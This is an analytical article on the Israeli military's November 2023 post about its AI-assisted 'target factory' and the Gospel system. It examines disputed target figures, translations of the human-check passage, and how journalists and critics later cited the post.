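# The Israeli military's November 2023 "target factory" post about the Gospel system

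## The Gospel and what the Israeli military had said about it before the war

On 2 November 2023, in the fourth week of its war in Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published a short Hebrew post on its website about its "target factory", the organisation that finds targets for its forces to strike. The IDF said that a system based on artificial intelligence (AI), called Habsora or "the Gospel", was helping to produce targets at a fast pace. Writers on military AI still cite the post because it came from the IDF itself, whereas much of the other detail about the Gospel comes from unnamed officers.

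The Gospel is software that processes intelligence and recommends possible targets, mainly buildings and other sites, for an intelligence analyst to examine. Since 2024 the IDF has described it more modestly than it did in the November 2023 post. In 2026, Ynetnews' *The first AI war* cited foreign reports that Israel was using the Gospel in the war with Iran.

In the years before the war, from May 2021 onwards, IDF officers talked about AI and targets to reporters, retired American generals and conference audiences, usually as a success story. This public record contradicts *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, an article on the defence news site Defense Mirror, which calls the November post "perhaps the first official acknowledgement" of an AI-based targeting system.

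### How intelligence becomes a target

In military planning, a target is a place, object or person that officers have identified, located and judged lawful to attack. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, gave individual fighters, rocket launchers and command posts as examples in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, a report by Brumfiel (2023) for the American broadcaster NPR. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military gain. A target file therefore needs evidence of what the target is and an estimate of who is near it.

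The Washington Post described the traditional Israeli procedure in a December 2024 investigation, citing people familiar with it. Analysts reviewed intercepted messages, drone footage and other material, and had to confirm findings with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated the proposed target, and it entered the target bank, a list of precise coordinates that could point to one tunnel or one floor of an apartment building. Analysts had to keep each entry up to date. A commander decides later whether to approve a strike, and a bank can hold thousands of targets that nobody ever attacks, so the number of targets produced does not measure how many strikes took place.

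According to Mimran, other programs first gather and classify the intelligence data, and the Gospel then makes a recommendation to an analyst. Mimran told NPR that the Gospel "imitates what a group of intelligence officers used to do".

### Why the IDF set up the Targets Directorate

The IDF valued long target lists well before it had software to help produce them. When Gabi Ashkenazi stepped down as chief of staff in 2011, he ceremonially handed the "book of targets" to his successor, Benny Gantz. Gur Laish, a reserve colonel who had headed campaign planning in the air force, opened his essay *אלה לא המטרות* ("These Are Not the Targets"), published in the IDF's own journal, with that scene. He used it to represent a school of thought in the IDF which holds that striking enough targets will win a war, and set out to examine whether such a strategy could work.

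Running out of targets is a serious problem for an air force that plans this way, and Israel's did so repeatedly. In earlier conflicts it had hit every target it knew about after a few weeks, according to *Israel's Targeting AI* by Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The shortage also carried a legal risk. In an article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence, Mimran recalled that lower-quality targets had led to violations of humanitarian law in the past. Mimran supports the Gospel partly because its 200th target rests on intelligence as good as its first, though that is a supporter's judgement rather than a measurement.

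Military Intelligence set up the Targets Directorate in March 2019, under the IDF's new chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, as a standing organisation that would fill the target bank before a war began. (English-language sources also call it the Targets Center or Targets Division.) Its hundreds of officers and soldiers combine drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on people's movements. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed seven current and former intelligence officers, told Democracy Now! (2023) that 2019 was a good starting date for the use of AI to mark targets in Gaza.

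Much of the early work was administrative. A task force of retired American officers visited Israel after the May 2021 conflict for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington group that promotes military ties between the two countries. JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) says Military Intelligence had to put its material in a single database that algorithms could process, move old systems to a new cloud architecture and loosen its classification rules. Military Intelligence also disbanded some units that performed badly or resisted. The directorate connected existing sensors to AI, and Kochavi later said "we almost didn't have to build new" ones.

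### The development of the Gospel

Brumfiel reports, citing posts on the IDF's website, that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, built the Gospel. One of the earliest public mentions Brumfiel found was of a top innovation award the system won in 2020, three years before the November post. The article does not name the body that gave the award.

Most of the detail about how the Gospel works came out only in the Washington Post investigation. According to the newspaper's sources, the Gospel comprises hundreds of predictive algorithms that analysts can query and that draw on a shared store of intelligence the military calls "the pool". One of the algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging where it buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Yossi Sariel, who took command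 of Unit 8200 in February 2021, championed the system and wanted machine learning to remove what he called the "human bottleneck" in producing targets.

Some officers had doubts that they did not voice publicly. Two of the newspaper's sources said an internal audit had found that a program for processing Arabic was less accurate than a human officer. Senior commanders who read the daily intelligence reports could not tell whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person.

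Outside experts have disagreed about how much of the analysis the software does before a person receives its recommendation. Sylvia thought it unlikely that any military, even the IDF, would trust a machine to weigh every kind of source and produce finished targets. According to RUSI, the software more probably identifies patterns and areas of interest, and people create the target. The Washington Post's sources described a more capable system, whose algorithms produce the coordinates of tunnels and rockets for an analyst to vet. In both accounts, the recommendation goes through a person before a target enters the target bank.

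### The May 2021 conflict

The IDF first used the Gospel in war during Operation Guardian of the Walls, 11 days of fighting with Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in May 2021. Within days of the ceasefire, The Jerusalem Post published *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war*, an article based on briefings by IDF officers. It named three systems: Alchemist, which warned troops of possible attacks; Depth of Wisdom, which mapped tunnels; and the Gospel. Its account of the Gospel was close to the one the IDF gave in November 2023. It said that the system generated recommendations, staff in Military Intelligence turned them into targets, and the air force received the targets to strike.

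That summer, a senior officer told Anna Ahronheim of the same newspaper that a new centre "produces hundreds of targets relevant to developments in the fighting", so that the military could fight for as long as it needed to. Ahronheim also reported, in *The IDF at the Forefront of Artificial Intelligence*, that the target bank for Lebanon had grown to 20 times its size in the 2006 war.

JINSA's October 2021 assessment gives the fullest public prewar description of the method. It does not use the name Gospel, but Blaise Misztal, the group's vice president for policy, later discussed it with NPR as an account of one of the system's first trials. Over several years, the IDF had collected billions of pieces of intelligence on Gaza. Machine learning picked out patterns typical of rocket launchers or command posts, and analysts in "man-machine teams" reviewed the results. The IDF had the resulting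 target files ready before the fighting started. It struck more than 1,500 targets in 11 days, about as many as in 50 days in 2014. By the second half of the conflict, it had used up much of its prepared list and was again short of targets. This time, it used fresh data from aircraft, drones and tanks to produce several hundred new ones within days, work that could previously have taken a year.

According to the same passage, the IDF had no data to teach its algorithms what is *not* a target, because nobody had kept records of the candidates that analysts had examined and rejected. A program that learns to sort things needs examples of both kinds. From confirmed rocket sites alone, it can learn what rocket sites have in common, but not how to distinguish them from a farm shed that happens to share some of those features. A system trained this way will tend to recommend too many sites, and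 its makers cannot test it against past mistakes, so analysts have to catch the errors.

JINSA is credible on this point because its report otherwise praises the IDF's technology and finds that the IDF's operations complied with the law. It is unclear whether the IDF fixed the flaw before October 2023. Misztal told NPR that "hopefully" it had.

The Gospel is usually credited, as in Brumfiel's account, with about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in 2021. That figure probably comes from a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023 by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom the press could identify only as Colonel Yoav. *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes him as saying that new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" during the operation, but does not mention the Gospel. The tool that Yoav described at most length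 finds people. It starts from a known group, maps their close contacts, ranks the results and improves with feedback from intelligence officers. Ynetnews, covering the same event, reported that it could pick out "dangerous individuals" in seconds. This sounds more like Lavender, a separate IDF database of suspected members of armed groups, than like a system for finding buildings.

Later writers linked the two. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), from the law of war centre at the US military academy, introduces the Gospel and then attributes the 200 targets to the tool from Yoav's talk. The Washington Post, also citing a talk by a Unit 8200 commander at Tel Aviv University, reports that 450 targets were hit with the help of data science. In Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*, the researcher Liran Antebi credits 200 targets in 12 days to the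 IDF as a whole. If the Gospel does collect the output of many smaller programs, some of these discrepancies may be differences in naming. But "200 of 1,500" also compares targets produced with targets struck, and it is safer to read it as a rough measure of what Unit 8200's AI tools added in 2021 than as the Gospel's own output.

### Kochavi's machine

The best-known figures come from Kochavi, who retired as chief of staff in January 2023 and gave a long interview that June, on the 30th according to The Jewish Press (2024). In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, Kochavi cited the Targets Directorate as an example of what AI had done for the IDF. He said the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, but in May 2021 "this machine created 100 targets in a single day", and the IDF attacked half of them.

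In that sentence, the machine that turns data into targets is the directorate, which Kochavi had just described as "a unit comprising hundreds of officers and soldiers, powered by AI capabilities". Later accounts often leave out the soldiers. The Washington Post, for example, gives the figures as 50 targets a year "before the Gospel" and 100 a day after it, which suggests that one program made the whole difference. Kochavi did not mention the Gospel in that passage.

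The comparison is also the most dramatic of several by Israeli officials and experts. Six months earlier, Kochavi had made a much smaller claim at a Military Intelligence conference, reported in JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month as it did in a year'*. The last column below is calculated from each speaker's numbers.

| Speaker | Reported by | What got the credit | Comparison | Implied speed-up |
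|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, December 2022 | JNS | Targets Directorate | A year's targets in "a month or two" | 6 to 12 times |
| Colonel Yoav, February 2023 | The Jerusalem Post | Unit 8200's digital methods | 200 targets in 10 days, against almost a year | About 35 times |
| Kochavi, June 2023 | Ynetnews | Targets Directorate | 100 a day, against 50 a year | About 730 times |
| Mimran, December 2023 | Brumfiel | The Gospel and associated systems | 200 in 10–12 days, against 50–100 in 300 days for 20 officers | 50 to 120 times |

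Kochavi's two figures differ by a factor of at least 60, perhaps partly because the December claim covered several fronts, while the June one compared a wartime peak in Gaza with an ordinary year. War makes targets easier to find, because fighters reveal their positions to overhead sensors when they move and launch rockets. Some of the increase would have come without any new software, and none of these speakers tried to separate the effect of the war from that of the software.

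In July 2023, three months before the war, IDF officials confirmed to Bloomberg that the military used AI to select targets for air strikes. They also described another program, Fire Factory, which calculates munition loads and assigns targets to aircraft. Human operators approved the targets and the attack plans, according to Ynetnews' *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report*.

So the IDF had an established practice, and often boasted about it, well before the November post, but it had not prepared to use the practice on the scale that followed. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, an admiring report on the Targets Directorate from the first weeks of the war, concedes that the scope of the fighting caught the directorate off guard. Military Intelligence had never simulated a full war against Hamas, even in a drill.

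## What the post of 2 November 2023 said

The IDF published the post on Thursday 2 November, 27 days into the war and about a week into its ground offensive in Gaza. Most of the post is about the Targets Directorate, with one short passage on the Gospel. Brumfiel calls it a blog post, while Defense Mirror calls it a press release. The original is in Hebrew, and the quotations here come from English translations in the press.

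The translations agree on the main points but differ in some details, two of which change the meaning. They disagree on whether a match between the machine and the analyst is a goal or a rule, and on whether the IDF had attacked 12,000 targets or only identified them.

The fullest English summary of the post is in van der Hoeven's *AI picks targets in Gaza war*, an article on the robotics website Rocking Robots. Its opening paragraph calls the whole target factory Gospel, but its later summary of the post distinguishes Gospel from the factory.

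### What the IDF wrote about the Targets Directorate

According to van der Hoeven, the IDF wrote that the target factory had worked around the clock during the first month of combat. Regular soldiers and reservists skilled in decoding, cyber operations and research staffed the directorate. Since 2019 it had aimed to produce targets on a large scale and negate Hamas's capabilities in Gaza. It worked with the intelligence branches of the air force and navy, and with the intelligence centre of Southern Command, the regional headquarters responsible for Gaza.

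Press reports use "center" and "directorate" almost interchangeably, but *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (IsraelDefense, 2019) described the centre as one part of the directorate. An IDF figure for the centre may therefore not cover everything the directorate and its partners produced.

The post says that ground troops received intelligence and targets prepared with the updated operational plan. It says the targets also went in real time to Southern Command's fire centre, which worked with the air force and navy to carry out hundreds of attacks "in an instant".

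The IDF mentioned a project called "Pillar of Fire". Brumfiel explains that it is an app on the military smartphones and other devices that commanders carry, and that the directorate can use it to send existing targets directly to ground forces. Ynetnews reported on another new app, "Benji", which the directorate's technologists developed early in the war to assign a bomb, missile or shell to each target immediately. In one case, about six minutes passed between detecting an anti-tank squad and hitting it from the air. Some of the speed that the IDF advertised therefore came from sending targets and assigning weapons faster, which is separate from the Gospel's work of recommending targets.

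In Brumfiel's version of the post, an unnamed spokesperson says that the system lets the military produce targets for precise attacks on Hamas infrastructure, "causing great damage to the enemy and minimal harm to those not involved". The Guardian's article of 1 December 2023 on the Gospel has nearly the same sentence but attributes it to a senior official describing the unit, which fits a post that is mainly about the directorate. In both versions, the claim about civilians is a statement of intent. The English versions do not support it with an error rate, an estimate of civilian casualties or a comparison with targets that analysts found without the software.

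### What the IDF wrote about the Gospel

Defense Mirror has the longest direct translation of the passage on the Gospel. The system "allows the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast ...". It uses AI to extract updated intelligence quickly and automatically, then "produces a recommendation for the researcher", meaning the intelligence analyst. The goal is "a complete match between the machine's recommendation" and a person's identification.

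The IDF did not give a number for the "fast pace". Van der Hoeven and Defense Mirror both used Kochavi's figure of 100 targets a day instead, which referred to the whole directorate in May 2021.

The sentence about a complete match is the most important in the passage because it is the only description of how a person checks the software. It could describe a safeguard, in which an analyst examines the intelligence and the target goes forward only if the analyst's conclusion matches the software's recommendation. Van der Hoeven reads it this way, writing that there "must be a match". But in Defense Mirror's translation the match is a goal, which could equally mean that the developers want the software to recommend exactly what a good analyst would have chosen. A goal of that kind does not specify what an analyst should do when the match fails.

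Brumfiel gives a different summary, in which the analyst receives the recommendation and decides whether to pass it on to soldiers in the field. In this version, the analyst can veto the recommendation but does not have to make a separate identification.

The difference matters because agreement is good evidence only if the two judgements are independent. An analyst who works from the raw intelligence without seeing the recommendation can catch the machine's mistakes, but one who sees the recommendation first, and has little time, may accept it, which would still produce a complete match. The translated passage does not make clear which of these the IDF meant, or how often analysts disagreed with the Gospel. Records of those disagreements would also have provided the examples of non-targets that JINSA found missing from the training data in 2021.

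### Other announcements on the same day

The post was part of a wider publicity effort. On the same day, a senior intelligence officer spoke to reporters about the directorate's work. The Times of Israel reported that hundreds of soldiers were producing new targets "on a large scale", and that Military Intelligence was using AI and automated tools to "produce reliable targets quickly and accurately". The officer said that other new tools were giving ground forces immediate updates on targets for the first time.

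The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) also reported that the AI-led target bank had helped forces destroy 150 tunnel targets on the first day of the invasion. The newspaper, which had visited the unit's headquarters that spring, reported that the unit used to find and approve 10 targets in 10 days and now managed about 100 in the same time. This tenfold increase was far smaller than Kochavi's. Before 2019, nobody would have spent time on a vague report placing a low-level Hamas member near a small, partly hidden "green and orange wall". By 2023, the unit had enough capacity to follow up such reports and still search for senior commanders.

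Staff also had to keep checking existing targets. According to World Israel News' *With 12,000 terrorist positions struck, IDF using AI to locate Gaza targets* (2023), the system helped remove sites that forces had already hit, that armed groups seemed to have abandoned, or where civilians had since appeared. The list at any moment therefore does not include every target ever found.

The air force made its own announcement on social media. According to Defense Mirror, the air force credited the strikes to cooperation between Military Intelligence, the air force, the navy and Southern Command, and referred to the same "updated operational plan" as the post. The two texts probably drew on the same prepared material.

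None of these reports names the Gospel. A month later, Defense Mirror wrote that the international media had largely missed the post. They had largely missed the system's name, but English-language Israeli news sites had reported the IDF's use of AI to find targets in Gaza well before the war, and did so again on the day the post appeared.

### Had the IDF attacked 12,000 targets, or identified them?

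The post's best-known number is 12,000. In van der Hoeven's summary, the IDF had attacked that many targets in Gaza. The Guardian reported that the directorate had identified more than 12,000. Ynetnews used both descriptions, with 12,000 targets "identified" in its headline and the directorate "striking over 12,000 targets" in the article.

The evidence strongly favours "attacked". The Times of Israel and the air force's announcement both give 12,000 as the number of targets struck. The senior officer quoted by The Jerusalem Post put it at over 11,000, which may reflect an earlier cut-off or cautious rounding. The 12,000 figure also fits the IDF's later strike totals. About a week afterwards, Israel National News reported more than 15,000 targets struck, and by mid-December Brumfiel was reporting more than 22,000.

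The 12,000 targets over 27 days average about 440 a day. By December, according to Brumfiel, the IDF was speaking of up to 250 a day.

These totals are less reliable than they look because the IDF did not always count the same things. Its daily summary for 4 December 2023 lists more than 17,300 "strategic targets" attacked in Gaza and, separately, more than 5,000 attacked in "combined activity". In its summary for 21 December, the first number rose to 22,000 and the second fell to 3,500. A running total cannot fall, so the IDF must have changed what it counted. The two numbers from 4 December add up to 22,300, which suggests that the IDF merged the two categories in the later figure of 22,000. The 3,500 may cover only the period after the truce ended on 1 December, since Brumfiel gives the same number for air force strikes in that period.

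### How many targets were new?

The IDF said the directorate had found about 1,200 new targets during the war, far fewer than the number struck, but reports disagree about the period this figure covers. The Times of Israel linked it to the ground offensive, which had begun the previous Friday. That would mean about 170 new targets a day. Defense Mirror quoted the air force as saying the targets were "criminalized during the fighting". "Criminalized" is probably a literal translation of a Hebrew military term for marking something as hostile. "The fighting" could mean the whole war, in which case the rate was about 44 a day.

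Ynetnews reports an average of 150 targets a day, which supports the higher rate, but its figures are inconsistent. It also says that the directorate started the war with several thousand targets in Gaza and had since tripled its list. At 150 a day, the directorate would have added about 4,050 targets in 27 days, enough to triple a list of about 2,000 to roughly 6,000. That is half the number of targets that Ynetnews says the IDF had struck. If the list had instead tripled to 12,000, the directorate must have added about 8,000 targets, or nearly 300 a day.

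A count from the following spring points to the lower rate. IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024), with operational data to 2 April 2024, lists more than 3,600 targets that the IDF marked during the war using the Military Intelligence target centre, besides those marked earlier. At 150 a day, the centre would have reached 3,600 by 30 October 2023, three days before the post. Either the pace fell sharply soon afterwards, or the 150 included something else, such as old targets that analysts had updated and reissued.

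The table sets the figures side by side. The daily rates are calculated from the totals, except for the Ynetnews average.

| What the figure counts | Reported by | Total | Period | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets struck | The Times of Israel | Over 12,000 | 7 October to 2 November 2023 | About 440 |
| New targets, if counted from the ground offensive | The Times of Israel | About 1,200 | 27 October to 2 November 2023 | About 170 |
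| New targets, if counted from the start of the war | Defense Mirror | About 1,200 | 7 October to 2 November 2023 | About 44 |
| Targets produced | Ynetnews | Not given | Not given | 150 |
| Targets struck from the air | IDF | About 32,000 | 7 October 2023 to 2 April 2024 | About 180 |
| Targets marked during the war | IDF | Over 3,600 | 7 October 2023 to 2 April 2024 | About 20 |

On the day of the post, the senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that the IDF was generating and striking 90% of targets in real time, which is very hard to reconcile with the other claims. If this applied to all 11,000 targets struck, 9,900 would have been new, about eight times the figure of 1,200. However, the newspaper's sentence is loosely worded and may refer only to targets that the directorate helped to hit during the invasion. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uncovers Hamas weapons cache, terror lab inside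 Gaza* (2023), citing Israeli media, reported that forces had struck more than 2,500 targets in the first days of the ground offensive, in the week to about 5 November. Even if forces had hit all 1,200 new targets in that week, these would account for less than half of the total.

### Why 12,000 is not the Gospel's output

The figure of 12,000 in the post is a count of attacks. Because the same short text mentions the Gospel, the post can be misread as claiming that the system had produced 12,000 targets in under a month, which the IDF's own figures rule out. The Gospel produces recommendations, which an analyst can reject and a commander may never act on. Many of the targets struck also came from the several thousand that the directorate had on file before 7 October.

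Even the whole directorate's targets do not easily account for the total. If it began the war with 4,000 targets in Gaza and marked another 3,600 by April 2024, it had supplied 7,600, less than a quarter of the 32,000 that the IDF struck from the air. Aircraft may have hit the same site several times, with each attack counted separately, or one target file may have covered several points to strike. Troops in contact with the enemy also call in strikes on positions they can see, and these strikes need not go through the target centre. The published figures do not show how much each of these contributed.

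The 1,200 new targets do not measure the Gospel's output either. Analysts may have found some of them without its help, and the system may have recommended many of the older targets in the years before the war. When Brumfiel asked about the Gospel in December 2023, the IDF did not respond directly, and it remained unknown how many of the system's recommendations had led to strikes.

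## How journalists and critics used the post as confirmation

The November post attracted almost no attention outside Israel for four weeks. On 30 November 2023, intelligence officers accused the IDF, through two small news outlets, of using the Gospel to bomb people's homes on a huge scale. Journalists now had a reason to look for official confirmation that the system existed, and they found it in the post. Many later writers have cited the IDF's statement and the officers' testimony together without making clear which source made which claim.

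### The +972 investigation

The accusations appeared in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham published jointly with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The article is mostly about how the IDF chose its targets in the first weeks of the war, and it covers the Gospel as one part of that.

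The +972 article cites the post, as "a statement from the IDF Spokesperson on Nov. 2", to help explain why the air force still had targets to bomb. Officers from earlier wars said that 100 to 200 attacks a day had used up every target of military value within 10 days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. This time the IDF had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, and was still attacking after nearly two months. The article suggests that the explanation "may lie" in the post, which said the Gospel produced targets at a fast pace.

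The "may" was justified, because by the IDF's own count the directorate had produced only about 1,200 new targets when the post appeared, a tenth of the number the military had struck. New targets from the directorate therefore cannot explain most of the bombing. The investigation also offers two explanations that don't involve software. Commanders had accepted far more civilian deaths than before, and they had expanded attacks on places that were not distinctly military. Either change makes targets of buildings that officers would once have rejected. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets were "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Three of the sources said the military struck these to put pressure on the civilian population.

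+972 quoted the IDF's claims of speed, high-quality intelligence and minimal harm to non-combatants. Its passage on the post leaves out the IDF's description of the check, a sentence about matching the machine's recommendation with an identification made by a person. Readers therefore saw the claim about speed next to testimony about hasty checks, without that description.

### The Guardian and NPR

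The Guardian published its article the next day and counted the post among "little-noticed statements" by the IDF. It used the post to establish that the Gospel existed and that the IDF was using it against Hamas. Its sources added that the directorate had helped build a database of 30,000 to 40,000 suspected militants, and that systems such as the Gospel had played a critical role in listing people the IDF had authorised its forces to kill.

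The English versions of the post do not mention such lists. In +972's translation, however, a senior official promises that Hamas operatives "are not immune — no matter where they hide". This is consistent with a policy of bombing operatives at home, but too vague to confirm one.

The Guardian also wrote that the directorate had identified 12,000 targets, although 12,000 was almost certainly the number of attacks. The mistake made the post look like stronger confirmation than it was, because readers who believe that one unit found 12,000 targets in less than a month will readily believe that nobody had time to check them.

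On 14 December, Brumfiel summarised the post for NPR and separated the two kinds of evidence more clearly. He attributed the description of the system to the IDF, reported the accusations separately and told readers that NPR had not verified them. But he simplified the accusations. In his summary, +972 asserts that the IDF used the Gospel to manufacture targets so that it could keep bombing and punish the population. The investigation links the aim of hurting civilians mainly to the power targets, and presents the Gospel as one reason why there were so many targets of all kinds. Only one source connected the Gospel to that aim, calling automatic target production a realisation of the Dahiya Doctrine, an Israeli approach from the 2006 Lebanon war that calls for overwhelming force against civilian infrastructure.

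Some writers continued to overlook the post. AFCEA reported that the system was identified as Habsora after +972's investigation. The IDF had published the name four weeks before that investigation, and The Jerusalem Post had printed it in 2021.

### Which claims rest on the post

The table separates the IDF's claims in the post from the claims that +972 took from its anonymous sources.

| Claim | Basis |
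|---|---|
| The Gospel exists, and the IDF used it in this war | The post |
| It uses AI to recommend targets quickly | The post |
| A person also identifies the target | The post, which describes a match as the goal |
| It recommends the homes of suspected operatives, including junior ones | Several intelligence sources |
| A person looks at each target, but only briefly | One former intelligence officer |
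| The army values quantity over quality | The same former officer |
| Superiors judge staff by how many targets they produce | One source who worked in the directorate |
| Target files state how many civilians a strike on a home may kill | Five sources |

Seven sources are a substantial number for a secret programme, but the claims about human review, which other writers quote most often, come from only one or two of them. Some of the sources may also not have served in the war they were describing. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that the IDF had not routinely marked the homes of junior Hamas members in the past, but began the account of current practice with "To my understanding".

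The source from the directorate said, "We work quickly and there is no time to delve deep into the target." This testimony is more valuable because the source was describing their own work. A year later, The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Washington Post investigation, reported that senior officers had argued among themselves about the quality of intelligence. That report shows that concern about quality went beyond +972's sources, though it does not confirm how long anyone spent on a target.

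The most specific figure for human review concerns people listed by Lavender, a different system. In April 2024, the Guardian quoted an intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each of these targets and felt like no more than a "stamp of approval". Abraham gave a looser figure for the Gospel in a France 24 interview in December 2023, saying that automation made it possible to create many targets while often spending less than a minute on each. He did not quote an officer for this figure.

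### How "target factory" became "mass assassination factory"

The IDF used "target factory" as praise for an organisation of people and software. A former intelligence officer told +972 that the Gospel enabled the army to run a "mass assassination factory", accusing it of killing individual operatives in large numbers, often by bombing their homes. The source from the directorate also compared the work to a factory, complaining that it was rushed.

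+972 quoted the former officer's phrase in its headline, but its passage on the post did not include the IDF's own term, "target factory". Many English-speaking readers would therefore have first encountered the factory image as an accusation.

Other headlines soon made the accusation sound like an established name. A December 2023 post on the website Antiwar.com had the title *Israel's 'Mass Assassination Factory'*. The BDS Movement, which campaigns for boycotts of Israel, went further. The full headline of its page *Everything is intentional* refers to Israel's "factory" of mass murder. Because only "factory" is in quotation marks, a reader cannot tell whether the word comes from the IDF or from its accuser. The page also calls the testimony "admissions" by intelligence and military officers, which could suggest that the army had confessed, although the IDF had told +972 that it attacks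 military targets and not civilians.

Writers more sympathetic to the IDF mixed up the phrases too. In February 2024, the Lieber Institute article criticised reporting that the IDF used AI as a "data-driven factory" to commit "mass assassinations", and blamed such commentary on misunderstandings of AI and the military. It later attributed "mass assassination factory" to "some outlets". This leaves out that the phrase came from a former Israeli intelligence officer and that the IDF had called its own organisation a factory. Mixing the phrases can make an anonymous accusation look official or make testimony from inside the army look like press exaggeration.

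### Does speed imply shallow review?

The critics' strongest argument combines the post with the officers' testimony. The IDF was proud of producing targets quickly, but each target needs a person's judgement, and analysts have limited time. More targets leave less time for each one, so the brief checks the officers described are what anyone would expect. On this view, the IDF had confirmed the conditions that make the testimony plausible, though it never confirmed the testimony itself.

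Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, similarly told Brumfiel that the volume of targets probably put pressure on reviewers and left their judgement "more and more constrained". Marta Bo, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told the Guardian that people could come to rely too much on such systems, a problem known as automation bias, even when they formally remained part of the decision. In *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, Bo and Dorsey (2024) linked the pursuit of speed to the harm that unregulated decision-support systems cause civilians.

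More analysts would relieve the time pressure that Suchman described, but analysts with plenty of time may still defer to the machine, and that problem needs a different remedy. Tal Mimran, who supports the Gospel, acknowledged that targeting officers may be tempted to think "life will be much easier if we flow with the machine". He warned of a new level of problems if the machine kept making the same kind of mistake. JINSA's finding about the missing records of rejected targets is a concrete reason to worry about such repeated mistakes.

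The speed at which the directorate found targets does not prove that its checks were brief, though. Software can shorten the search without shortening the checks, and the published numbers are consistent with longer checks. The directorate had hundreds of staff. Even if it had only 200 and found new targets at the higher estimated rate of 170 a day, it would have had more than one person's working day for each. The real figure was lower, because many staff had other jobs and analysts also had to examine candidates they rejected and recheck old targets. But if checks took less than a minute, that would have been the result of how commanders organised and rewarded the work, and the evidence for that is the testimony.

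Using a boast as evidence is also risky. Israeli claims about how much AI had sped up target production varied enormously before the war, and the IDF had an interest in impressing its public after the failure of 7 October. The post also described a human check. Critics who accept the claim about speed because it is official need a reason to dismiss the claim about human checking. The best reason is that several insiders described something different, so the critics' case again depends mainly on that testimony.

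In his RUSI article, Noah Sylvia doubted that the Gospel produced finished targets and questioned how much human work it could replace. He wrote that commanders would probably want several people to cross-check a recommendation, which would use up some of the time saved, and that military lawyers had to sign off on every target, even when there were hundreds in a day.

About nine months into the war, Sylvia partly changed his mind. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he wrote that the reporting on Lavender had "challenged many assumptions". He now thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike, and suggested that legal advice might amount to checking whether predicted deaths fell below a fixed limit. He thought the number of targets struck supported the argument that people were not thoroughly analysing each one. He still called the facts in +972's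 reporting contentious and said nobody could settle them without access to the IDF's systems. Sylvia is a useful witness because he began as a sceptic, but he changed his view because of later testimony and the scale of the bombing, not any new official detail about the Gospel.

Even some of the IDF's defenders accept part of the criticism. The Lieber Institute article describes the Gospel as a tool whose recommendations commanders may ignore, but says automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting. An article in issue 76 of the legal journal *JUSTICE* accepts that rapid target suggestions can be seen as leaving no room for meaningful human judgement, and so falling short of the legal duty to take precautions. It responds that standing procedures govern how the IDF uses AI. That defence depends on officers having followed the procedures under pressure, which +972's sources disputed.

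The critics also disagree about what the destruction of Gaza proves. Suchman asked how the IDF could explain such devastation if the system worked as claimed. Sylvia's first article reached almost the opposite conclusion: because the IDF had dense surveillance and precise weapons, it must have foreseen and accepted most of the civilian harm from its air strikes. One of +972's sources said much the same: "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." If that is right, many civilians died because commanders accepted their deaths, and a more accurate Gospel or a slower review would not necessarily have saved them. The post does not confirm that commanders deliberately accepted civilian deaths, or the separate accusation that targets were reviewed carelessly.

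### Later citations, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, Suchman argued in an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that the war in Gaza had shifted the case for AI targeting from precision to the rate of destruction. She relied on +972 and on a remark by the IDF's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". But Hagari was talking about the bombing in general, on 9 October 2023, more than three weeks before the post. In the post, the IDF still claimed both speed and precision. Her essay is therefore better evidence of how critics judged Israel's conduct than of a change in how the IDF justified its software.

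Human Rights Watch is the clearest case of a human rights group using the IDF's own publication. Its September 2024 questions and answers on Israel's digital tools referred to a 2023 article on the IDF's website that mentions the Gospel by name, very probably the November post. Most of its description of the system came from media reports. It said that the Gospel identifies four categories of target, including family homes and power targets, but in +972's article those categories covered everything that Israeli aircraft struck, whether or not the Gospel had recommended it. Human Rights Watch also thought the system likely learns from confirmed examples and unlabelled data, but acknowledged having less information about the Gospel than about Lavender. It wrote that these tools are not autonomous weapons, because a person decides separately whether to attack.

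Academic writers have often relied on other people's summaries of the Gospel. For example, *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) refers readers to the Lieber Institute article when it introduces the system. In June 2024, the IDF published a longer explanation of its data tools, which gave writers a newer official source.

Uncertainty in early reporting can be lost when later writers repeat it. In December 2023, the Guardian wrote that it was not publicly known precisely what data the Gospel used, and quoted experts on what such systems typically analyse, such as drone footage and intercepted communications. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on the different kinds of military AI, repeats the experts' list almost word for word but presents it as fact about the Gospel. The list is plausible, but it does not appear in the IDF's translated passage on the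 Gospel.

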